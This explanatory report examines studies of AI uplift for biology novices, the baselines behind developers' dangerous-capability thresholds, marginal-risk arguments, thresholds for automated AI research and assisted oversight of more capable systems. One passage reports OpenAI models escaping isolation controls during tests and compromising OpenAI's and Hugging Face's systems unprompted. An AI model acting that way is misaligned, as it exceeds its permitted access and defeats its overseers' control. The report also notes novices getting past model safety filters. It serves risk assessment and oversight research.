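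The clearest gain was in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. But this is one of several comparisons, and one of them may well look significant by chance.

Partial progress matters more outside a trial than in one, because an attacker has no eight-week deadline. A person who has reached a late step may finish with more time, while someone who never worked out how to start probably won't. But the trial also made the work easier by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory and not requiring them to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

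### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. The first group was 10 people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each person served as their own comparison, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. The second group was 47 people with a scientific or technical background who could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks.

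AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At 5% accuracy, they are 5 / 95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

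When scores are low, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the scores, but the gap between them grows as scores rise. If the control group had scored 50%, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would put the AI group at 81%, only 1.6 times as high. Readers who see only "4.16 times" in a headline can't tell whether the AI group scored about four times as high or much less than that. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so AI clearly helped.

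One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers also use to test AI models alone. It asks about practical problems in virology, and some questions include images. For each question, the test-taker has to select every correct statement from a list, with no partial credit. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, which is why even experts' scores look low. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%.

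AI made no measurable difference on one set, a long virology design problem on which people scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups received the scientific paper that described the method. Finding the right source may be a large part of how AI helps novices. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

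Unlike Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not arrange for the models' safety filters to be off. Even so, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### The missing group of experts

Experts' scores were available on four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that, at least on these questions, a novice with AI can reach a level that used to require training. It does not show that novices with AI have caught up with experts who can use AI and consult colleagues, as experts now do.

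A fourth group, experts with AI, would have shown whether training still gives people an advantage. On the Virology Capabilities Test, unaided experts led unaided novices by about 17 points. If experts with AI had scored 28%, like novices with AI, training would no longer matter for questions like these, and the main concern would be how many more people could answer them. If experts with AI had instead scored 45%, they would have kept their 17-point lead. AI would then have raised both groups' scores by about 23 points, making the most capable people more capable too.

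There are reasons to expect something like the second result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it, but all their participants were close to beginners.

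A later exercise by Anthropic comes closer to filling the gap. It is described in the September 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

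So among trained biologists with AI, knowing the particular field still helped a little. But five teams is a very small sample, and microbiologists with PhDs know far more biology than the philosophy graduates in Zhang's study. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical problems that the model had not flagged, which a novice would be least able to do.

### Why did one study find so much more than the other?

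The most obvious explanation for the difference is physical skill. A novice can copy an AI's answer to a question, but the AI can't do the pipetting, and it may describe poorly what healthy cells look like. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in words. The difference can't be due to better AI, since both studies used similar models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

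Physical skill is only part of the explanation. One of Hong's tasks depended partly on analysing genetic sequences on a computer, which the models often got wrong. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In Zhang's study, AI raised the average score on a related design problem from 16.7% to 77.8%. The people who attempted that problem could program, which may have helped them get more from the models or check the models' output.

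The **length of the task** also matters. On six of Zhang's eight problem sets, novices got credit for each short question they answered correctly, whereas Hong's main measure required success at three laboratory tasks. Suppose 55 of 100 people pass the first stage of a project without AI, and only a tenth of those pass the second, so about 5.5 finish. If AI raises the number who pass the first stage to 69 but doesn't change the pass rate at the second, about 6.9 finish. The gain of 14 people at the first stage shrinks to 1.4 at the end, and a trial would need thousands of participants to detect it reliably.

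A third explanation is **how well people used the models**. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what was going wrong. The group's total use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. Yet people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the outcome. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

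Zhang's novices also got less from the models than they could have. Some had experience in testing AI, and all could compare answers from several models, but they still often scored lower than the models alone. People who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Doctors in the medical trials showed the same pattern when they kept their own wrong answers after seeing the right one.

### Which score should a risk assessor use?

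On Zhang's molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, unaided experts 32.5%, and novices with AI 25.3%. The novices could have outscored the experts by copying the AI's answers. An assessor who looked only at the assisted novices' score would miss this and conclude that AI leaves novices short of an expert.

For work done entirely at a computer, the assessor should usually take the higher of the two scores. The novices' score reflects the habits of a particular group in 2025, and habits can change even if the model doesn't. Someone with a strong motive can practise, read advice on prompting or hand the whole task to an AI agent. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of three computer-based biology tasks, every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert on all three, which an assessor would miss by looking only at how novices did with a chatbot.

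The score for AI alone can also overestimate what novices would get by copying its answers. Zhang and colleagues often compared novices with the best-scoring model, which novices could not have identified in advance. On a test about human pathogens, the average model scored 41.1%, and novices with AI scored 41.3%. The average model's score is a fairer estimate unless people have a way to identify the best model.

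Novices with AI sometimes outscore the AI alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found that the questions had been posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The novices could also search the web, whereas the models answered from a single prompt. Either the posted questions or the web access could account for the 6.7-point difference.

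Laboratory work often has no score for AI alone, so an assessor needs trials with people. This could change as laboratories automate. In one of Liu's experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. As machines become able to do more of a process, the assessor should look more at what AI achieves by itself.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

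If people in the control group use AI, uplift looks smaller than it is. Such use has become harder to prevent now that search engines show AI summaries above their results, because people can use AI without meaning to.

Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones and blocked all known AI tools, including search summaries, on both the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post in them, so that they could not ask other people for help. Participants were not supposed to study the tasks at home. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional help from AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

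Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and they recorded every request to the models on their own platform. They could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere, but most of those answering the written questions worked in person for an hourly wage and earned nothing extra for right answers. If some of the control group did use AI, the true uplift was larger than the study found. Neither method removes web pages written with AI, so a control group using today's internet still gets a little indirect help.

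Everyone in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial worked on the same tasks, and 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The trial therefore avoided the problem METR had with software developers, who held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Beginners had no established way of doing this work with AI, so they may have lost less than the developers by working without it.

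### Newer models

Anthropic's more recent trials have mostly tested trained biologists. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, this is because the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, so its newer tests measure whether a model can replace or speed up experts. The review recommends larger tests with people.

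In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a plan for recreating a known virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each plan contained. Any one of these would make the plan fail.

| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
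| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best plan had two critical failures. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, so in this case an assessor could use either score with little difference. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, which shows how much results can vary with groups of ten. However, the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours.

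By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports only modest differences between that model and Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests.

For Mythos 5.2, the published figures are estimates of how people would have done without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, in which graders judged that reproducing the participants' work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, which implies that the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. Of the 32 participants in the two scenarios, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model.

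These figures suggest a large effect, but nobody in the quoted results did the work unaided. The graders had to estimate how long it would take, and the developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI saved them even on their own work. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 may also partly reflect longer or more detailed reports written with Mythos 5.2, which would take longer to reproduce whether or not they were more useful. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

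Other developers' tests leave the same gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new biology tests in which OpenAI's model works alone. The tasks include predicting the results of unpublished experiments and running a simulated laboratory.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. This design can show whether releasing Beam adds to what people can already do with Kimi K3. Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a comparison between two models can't show this, because both might help equally. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier.

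None of these newer tests repeats Hong's laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. If only 7% of the control group succeeds, such a trial would need several hundred people to detect a doubling of the odds of success. It could use fewer people if more beginners were able to finish the tasks.

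## Which baseline should dangerous-capability thresholds use?

Developers should judge how dangerous a model is by comparing people who have it with people who have no AI, or who have only the tools of a fixed past year. They should consider rival models later, when they decide on safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. If the baseline rises with every new model, AI can become much more dangerous without any model crossing the threshold.

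### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compare with

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out.

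Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its thresholds by the additional harm expected from people misusing a model. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to "a baseline without generative AI", and this baseline applies to cyberattacks and manipulation as well as weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, for non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. The second, for novel weapons, concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for the second threshold, but names no baseline year for the first.

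| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Novices | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber (High and Critical) | Not always a person | No year given |
| Google, all misuse | Depends on the threat | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training | No year given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | For example, the best AI of 2023 |

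The specialist threshold would not work with an up-to-date baseline. Once any available model could replace the specialists, no team would "otherwise" have to recruit them, so no later model could cross the threshold. The 2023 example prevents this. Anthropic (2026) last revised the threshold in May, to more closely track the threat it was concerned about.

"Tools of 2021" and "no generative AI" are similar baselines, but they can give different results. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021. By 2026, cheaper laboratory equipment has raised this to 12% without generative AI, and novices using a new model reach 20%. The model's users are 15 points above the 2021 baseline but only 8 points above novices without generative AI. The other 7 points come from the equipment. OpenAI presumably would not attribute those points to the model, since it looks for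 "counterfactual" help, meaning help that makes a difference. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving both groups in a trial the same equipment.

The baseline for OpenAI's cyber thresholds is less clear. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that the next model removes nothing. OpenAI does use a dated baseline to decide which kinds of risk to track. The harm must be impossible to cause with existing tools and without advanced AI, and OpenAI's example of existing tools is again those of 2021. But the cyber thresholds themselves do not repeat the year.

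One way for a model to reach the Critical cyber threshold is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this threshold. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

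OpenAI can apply the Critical threshold without a control group because the threshold depends on what the model can do alone. But what counts as "well-protected" changes over time. If defenders use AI to fix their software, a well-protected system in 2028 will be harder to break into than one from 2021. The same model could then meet the threshold in one year and miss it a few years later. Testing every model on the same stored versions of the software would keep the standard fixed, but that standard would no longer describe the systems attackers face.

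OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, keeps the 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry and again gives no year for cyber. Its lowest weapons tier compares a model with public information or search engines, also without a year, although search engines now show AI summaries. The wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it is now building.

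### Three releases, one threshold

None of the three companies gives a number for how much help is too much. To see why the baseline matters, suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and that 10%, 15% and 20% succeed with three successive models. Suppose also that a rise of 10 percentage points triggers stronger safeguards.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
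|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who succeed | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Rise over the previous model | 5 (over no AI) | 5 | 5 |
| Rise over no AI | 5 | **10** | **15** |
| Rise over the first model | 0 | 5 | **10** |

If each release is compared with the previous model, none triggers the safeguards, even though novices have become four times as likely to succeed. If each is compared with no AI, the second release triggers them. The last row uses a fixed baseline that includes some AI, as in Anthropic's 2023 example, and the safeguards trigger one release later. The baseline's date matters because a later date exempts whatever harm the models of that time had already made possible.

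Comparing each model with the previous one also makes the result depend on the release schedule. If the developer had skipped the first two models and released only the third, the rise would have been 15 points and the safeguards would have applied. A company could stay below its own threshold by releasing smaller improvements more often.

Small steps between models are also harder to measure. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 680 people per group to tell 15% from 10%, but only about 140 per group to tell 15% from 5%. The large laboratory trial of novices had 153 people in total, so a trial of that size would usually miss a 5-point difference between two models.

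A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Testing people without AI is difficult, and the threshold stops distinguishing between models once all of them have passed it. The second is a reason to add higher thresholds, as all three companies have done in some areas, but not to move the old one.

The same problem could affect a newer idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up. The effect of such a limit depends heavily on whether the people in the comparison have AI.

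Suppose the AI's lead over the baseline is limited to 20 points, on a scale with no maximum. If the baseline is unaided people, who score 50, the AI may score up to 70. Now suppose the baseline is people who use the AI, and that using it closes 70% of the gap between their unaided score and the AI's, as in the invented example at the start of this report. The AI's lead over them is then 30% of its lead over unaided people, so the 20-point limit allows a lead over unaided people of 20 / 0.3, or about 67 points. If people could use the AI perfectly, they would always match it, and the limit would never apply.

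### Why rival models still matter

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible with other available tools, including other AI models. Once similar models are public, restricting one more may prevent little harm. A fixed baseline cannot show this because it excludes those models by design.

How much a developer's safeguards prevent depends on how easily people can switch to another model. Suppose 60 would-be attackers use a developer's model, which gives each of them a 20% chance of success, compared with 5% without AI. On average, 12 succeed. If safeguards block all 60 and they have no other model to use, 3 succeed, so the safeguards prevent 9 successes. Now suppose a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 45 of the 60 switch to it. On average, 9 of those 45 succeed, and so does about one of the other 15. The safeguards now prevent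 about 2 successes instead of 9.

Safeguards also cost money. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks its most capable models for dangerous activity, adds roughly 20% to computing costs. A developer that pays this while its rivals don't may fall behind. Anthropic argues more broadly that if responsible developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

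The argument becomes risky if companies use it to decide whether a model is dangerous in the first place. Suppose three companies each have a public model that raises novices' success rate from 5% to 20%. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because people could use either of the other two. By that reasoning, none of the models is dangerous, even though withdrawing all three would bring the success rate back to 5%.

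OpenAI and Google avoid this by making two separate decisions. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders first decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. For help with known biological and chemical threats, the group compares the model with the tools of 2021. It then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and considers the risk from other companies' models only at this stage. Google also classifies a model against the baseline without generative AI, but considers rival models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under its framework, for example, the marginal risk of Google's own release "is likely low" if similarly capable public models have few protections. Google may also lower the recommended security for a model if comparable public models have weaker security.

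The two-step approach keeps a public record that the model is dangerous, even if the company then decides that strong safeguards would achieve little. Governments can use that record to decide whether the whole industry needs rules. If companies had classified all three models as harmless, governments would have less reason to consider such rules.

Anthropic does something similar in its regular risk reports. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument is a major part of the justification, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

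These are requirements to explain a decision, though, and they do not limit how large the risk can be. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how the company's use of the argument has grown. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next major version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept its existing protections but started from a lower level of future protection, which it raises if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

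### Would OpenAI's conditions stop a race to the bottom?

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It sets three conditions:

1. Lowering the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
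3. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Suppose each company's safeguards have a score out of 100, and OpenAI starts at 80. A rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 50, and OpenAI lowers its own to 55. Then a third company releases one with safeguards of 20, and OpenAI drops to 25. OpenAI meets the third condition both times, because it is still more protective than the company it is responding to. If the rival follows the same rule, it can go from 50 to 22. The condition keeps each company above the one it responds to, but it lets all of them lower their safeguards almost to the level of the weakest.

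OpenAI does not specify the baseline for the first condition, and that baseline determines whether the condition would prevent this. If the company compares the risk just before and just after each change, every step can look small. Ten steps that each raise novices' success by one point would add 10 points without any single step looking meaningful. Comparing each model with the previous one is the same mistake. Measuring the total increase since a fixed date would detect this cumulative increase.

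The second condition, publicity, exposes OpenAI to criticism, which should discourage weak excuses. But competitors also learn that OpenAI's safeguards are now lower, which may give them grounds to lower their own.

The conditions also do not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the other developer improves its own, so a temporary lapse elsewhere could weaken OpenAI's safeguards permanently. OpenAI's leaders also consider other companies' models when making ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient, but the three conditions apply only when OpenAI formally reduces the safeguards it requires. A cautious company might never use this freedom to lower its standards, but the rules would not stop a less cautious one from doing so.

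Some of Anthropic's commitments push in the other direction. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its own work if necessary. A single careless competitor could prevent this stronger commitment from ever applying.

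### Defenders have AI too

Defenders can also gain from a new model. Suppose attackers break into 5 of 100 computer systems when nobody has AI. With AI they could break into 20, but defenders use the same AI to fix half of those 20 first. Attackers then break into 10, so AI adds 5 break-ins rather than the 15 it would add if only attackers had it. If defenders fixed 16 of the 20, attackers would break into 4, fewer than when nobody had AI.

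Google's cyber threshold could mean either the 5 or the 15, because the company measures "additional expected harm" against a baseline without generative AI but does not say whether defenders have AI in the comparison. It does take defenders into account when it recommends security levels, arguing that automated defence and social adaptation make very strict protection of a cyber-capable model unnecessary, even if state attackers might want to steal it.

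The credit should differ between kinds of threat. A software company can sometimes release a fix within hours, whereas a new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. Google cites how hard it is to build defences against some biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI notes that society would have few safeguards against a dangerous new pathogen. Even if AI helped to design a vaccine, people could remain unprotected for months.

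Even in software, defenders can find a flaw without fixing it in time. In the example, defenders might find 18 of the 20 vulnerable systems but repair only 6 in time, so attackers would still break into 14. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may be temporary. It also lists problems that AI has not removed, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

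An incident described in the same document suggests that defenders benefit from AI only if they are using it at the right time and in the right place. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Few organisations have better access to AI than these two, but that access did not prevent the breach. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

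Developers should therefore classify a model by how much it helps attackers. They should count the benefit to defenders when choosing safeguards, and judge that benefit by the flaws defenders have already fixed. This benefit is also a better argument for selective access than for unrestricted release. If trusted defenders get a model three months before everyone else, they can repair systems while attackers still have weaker tools. If a rival has already released a similar model, defenders no longer have that head start, and blocking them from the new model would do more harm than good.

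### Information that is already public

Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build on company safety frameworks. The companies' choice of baseline can therefore matter legally too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that SB 53 requires of the company, so its comparison with the tools of 2021 is now part of how OpenAI complies with the law.

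SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets a baseline. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The exclusion therefore applies if a textbook contains the same information, but not if the only other source is a rival developer's chatbot.

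This is close to a baseline without AI, and it keeps three companies from each excusing themselves by pointing to the others. But it could weaken over time. If someone publishes a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, the information arguably has a source other than a model, and the next developer might claim the exemption. Counting only sources published before a fixed date would prevent this. The exemption also covers only information, and a model does more than repeat a textbook when it answers a stream of questions about a failing experiment or carries out an attack itself.

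The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, lets a developer do less testing if it shows that its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must itself be safe, so a developer can't use a rival's dangerous and poorly protected model to excuse its own. Developers therefore save effort on models that add little risk, but they can't treat existing risk as acceptable just because it exists.

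### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, because fast progress could bring the other dangers before people can prepare for them. These thresholds need separate treatment because the people in the comparison are the company's own researchers, who already use AI every day, and because companies use two kinds of test with different baselines.

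| Developer | How much faster progress must be | Compared with | What AI must be able to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five times, for several months | The pace of 2024 | No replacement test, but a "superhuman research-scientist agent" also counts |
| Anthropic | Twice | The expected pace and the fastest past pace, both without much help from AI | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
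| Google | "Substantially" | Historical rates | Any team working on better AI, at about the same cost |

The middle columns take a company that uses AI and compare it with the past, or with an imagined present in which AI contributes little. The last column mostly compares AI alone with staff who use AI. If a company dismissed its researchers, the models would have to match what those researchers now produce with AI, not what they could produce without it.

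Suppose a company's researchers produce 100 units of work a year unaided and 300 with AI, while the AI alone produces 150. Their output has tripled, which could be enough to double the pace of progress, but the AI falls far short of replacing them. Now suppose a later AI produces 300 units alone, but progress is no faster than before because experiments have to wait for computers. That AI could replace the staff without having sped up progress. A
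threshold based on the pace of progress and one based on replacing staff can therefore give opposite results. As people get better at working with AI, it may speed up progress sooner but take longer to replace them.

Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 81 / 3 = 27 times in that year, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). So if AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, that work has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double.

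On the same figures, OpenAI's fivefold pace would require five normal years of progress in one, or a factor of 9⁵. If computing grew at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 3⁹, or nine normal years' worth. The conversion is rough because OpenAI measures progress by how long it takes to produce a new generation of models, but it suggests that OpenAI's Critical threshold for acceleration is much higher than Anthropic's.

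OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which a model reaches when its effect equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The baseline is fixed at those researchers in 2024, who already had AI tools, so it includes some AI.

Google doesn't specify which years its "historical rates" cover. If they come to include years in which AI was already helping, Google could miss a large speedup. For example, if each year's progress is 40% faster than the last, the pace never looks dramatically higher than the year before, but it nearly doubles in two years and almost triples in three. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a 2024 baseline, and Anthropic avoids it by excluding periods with significant AI help.

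Anthropic changed its test in July 2026 to address a different problem. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed from a ninefold improvement each year to a threefold one, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find. With AI, it stays ninefold. Two years of threefold improvement make a ninefold improvement, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it. But progress is no faster than in the past, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself.

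That definition of runaway progress is sensible, but it misses cases like the example, where AI is responsible for half of all progress and the people supervising it may no longer understand much of the work. If the slowdown ended, for instance because the company got far more computing power, the pace could jump with little warning. The replacement test might detect this earlier, but only if AI can do the whole job.

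Figures on how much a company uses AI don't show whether it has met either test. If a company reports that AI writes most of its code, that its agents complete half of the short research tasks staff give them, and that its models are improving at the usual rate, it has met neither the acceleration test nor the replacement test, though it may well have passed OpenAI's High threshold. Even if AI did half of all the work instantly, the company would finish its projects only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. To finish five times as fast, it would have to cut the time spent on the remaining work to a fifth of the original total.

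Companies should keep both tests, because they measure what different people could do with a model. Google recommends stronger security for a model that can replace a research team than for one that has only accelerated progress. It expects acceleration to come from models combined with the company's own ways of working, which a thief would not get. But if the stolen model could do the research alone, a thief with enough computing power could use it in place of a research team.

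## Can people with AI assistance oversee systems more capable than they are?

People with AI assistance can oversee some systems that outperform them, mainly when they can confirm the faults the assistant points out. If they have to rely on the assistant's judgment instead, their oversight is only as good as the assistant. An *assisted overseer* is a person who checks an AI system's work with the help of AI or other software.

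Such oversight is possible because checking work can be much easier than producing it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used a logic puzzle in which the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds. With 20 variables, there are over a million combinations. But a critic can show that an answer is wrong by naming one condition that fails, and anyone can confirm that in seconds. A business strategy is harder to check because it has no such list of conditions and its faults may take years to appear.

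### What adequate oversight requires

An overseer has to catch enough of a system's serious errors that the harm from the errors they miss is acceptable, without rejecting so much sound work that the system stops being useful. This doesn't require them to match the system's ability.

Suppose 50 pieces of an AI system's work each contain a serious fault. A person checking alone catches 60% of the faults, an AI assistant checking alone catches 80%, and when they work together the person accepts every correct flag from the assistant. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the faults, or four. But if the assistant already catches everything the person does, the person's check adds nothing and together they miss 20%, or ten. If the user can tolerate five missed faults, only the first pair is adequate, even though the individual catch rates are the same in both cases.

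But people don't accept every correct flag. In the trial with kidney cases, doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to GPT-5's right answer only about half the time. This table shows how the share of faults caught depends on how often people accept correct flags for faults they missed.

| Correct flags accepted | Independent misses | Assistant catches all that the person does |
|---|---|---|
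| 100% | 92% | 80% |
| 75% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 76% | 70% |

If the person's misses are independent of the assistant's, the pair catches more than the assistant alone only when the person accepts more than 62.5% of these flags. In the last column, the pair can never catch more than the assistant.

The assistant will also raise false alarms. If it flags 10% of the 950 sound pieces, the person sees 95 false alarms and 40 correct flags, so about 30% of the flags are correct. If a better system makes only 5 serious faults in 1,000 pieces, the same assistant produces 4 correct flags and about 100 false alarms, and a person who has learned to dismiss its flags could easily dismiss those 4 too. But even then only 5 faults get through, which the user can tolerate. A more capable system may therefore need less oversight, unless its errors do more harm, which they may well do because people tend to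 give more important work to systems they consider capable.

In practice, nobody knows how many faults there are. If the person and the assistant check separately, they can estimate the total by multiplying the numbers each found and dividing by the number both found. When their misses are independent, the person finds 30 of the 50 faults, the assistant finds 40, and both find 24 of the same ones. The estimate is then 30 × 40 / 24 = 50, which is correct. But if the assistant's 40 include all 30 that the person found, the estimate is 30 × 40 / 30 = 40, and the pair would conclude that they had found everything when ten faults remained.

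### Tests in which somebody knows the answers

To measure how many errors an overseer misses, researchers need a task on which someone else can reliably identify the right answer. In 2021, Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses tasks on which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge whether they succeeded. If a method of oversight works in many such tests, it may also work on systems that no expert can check.

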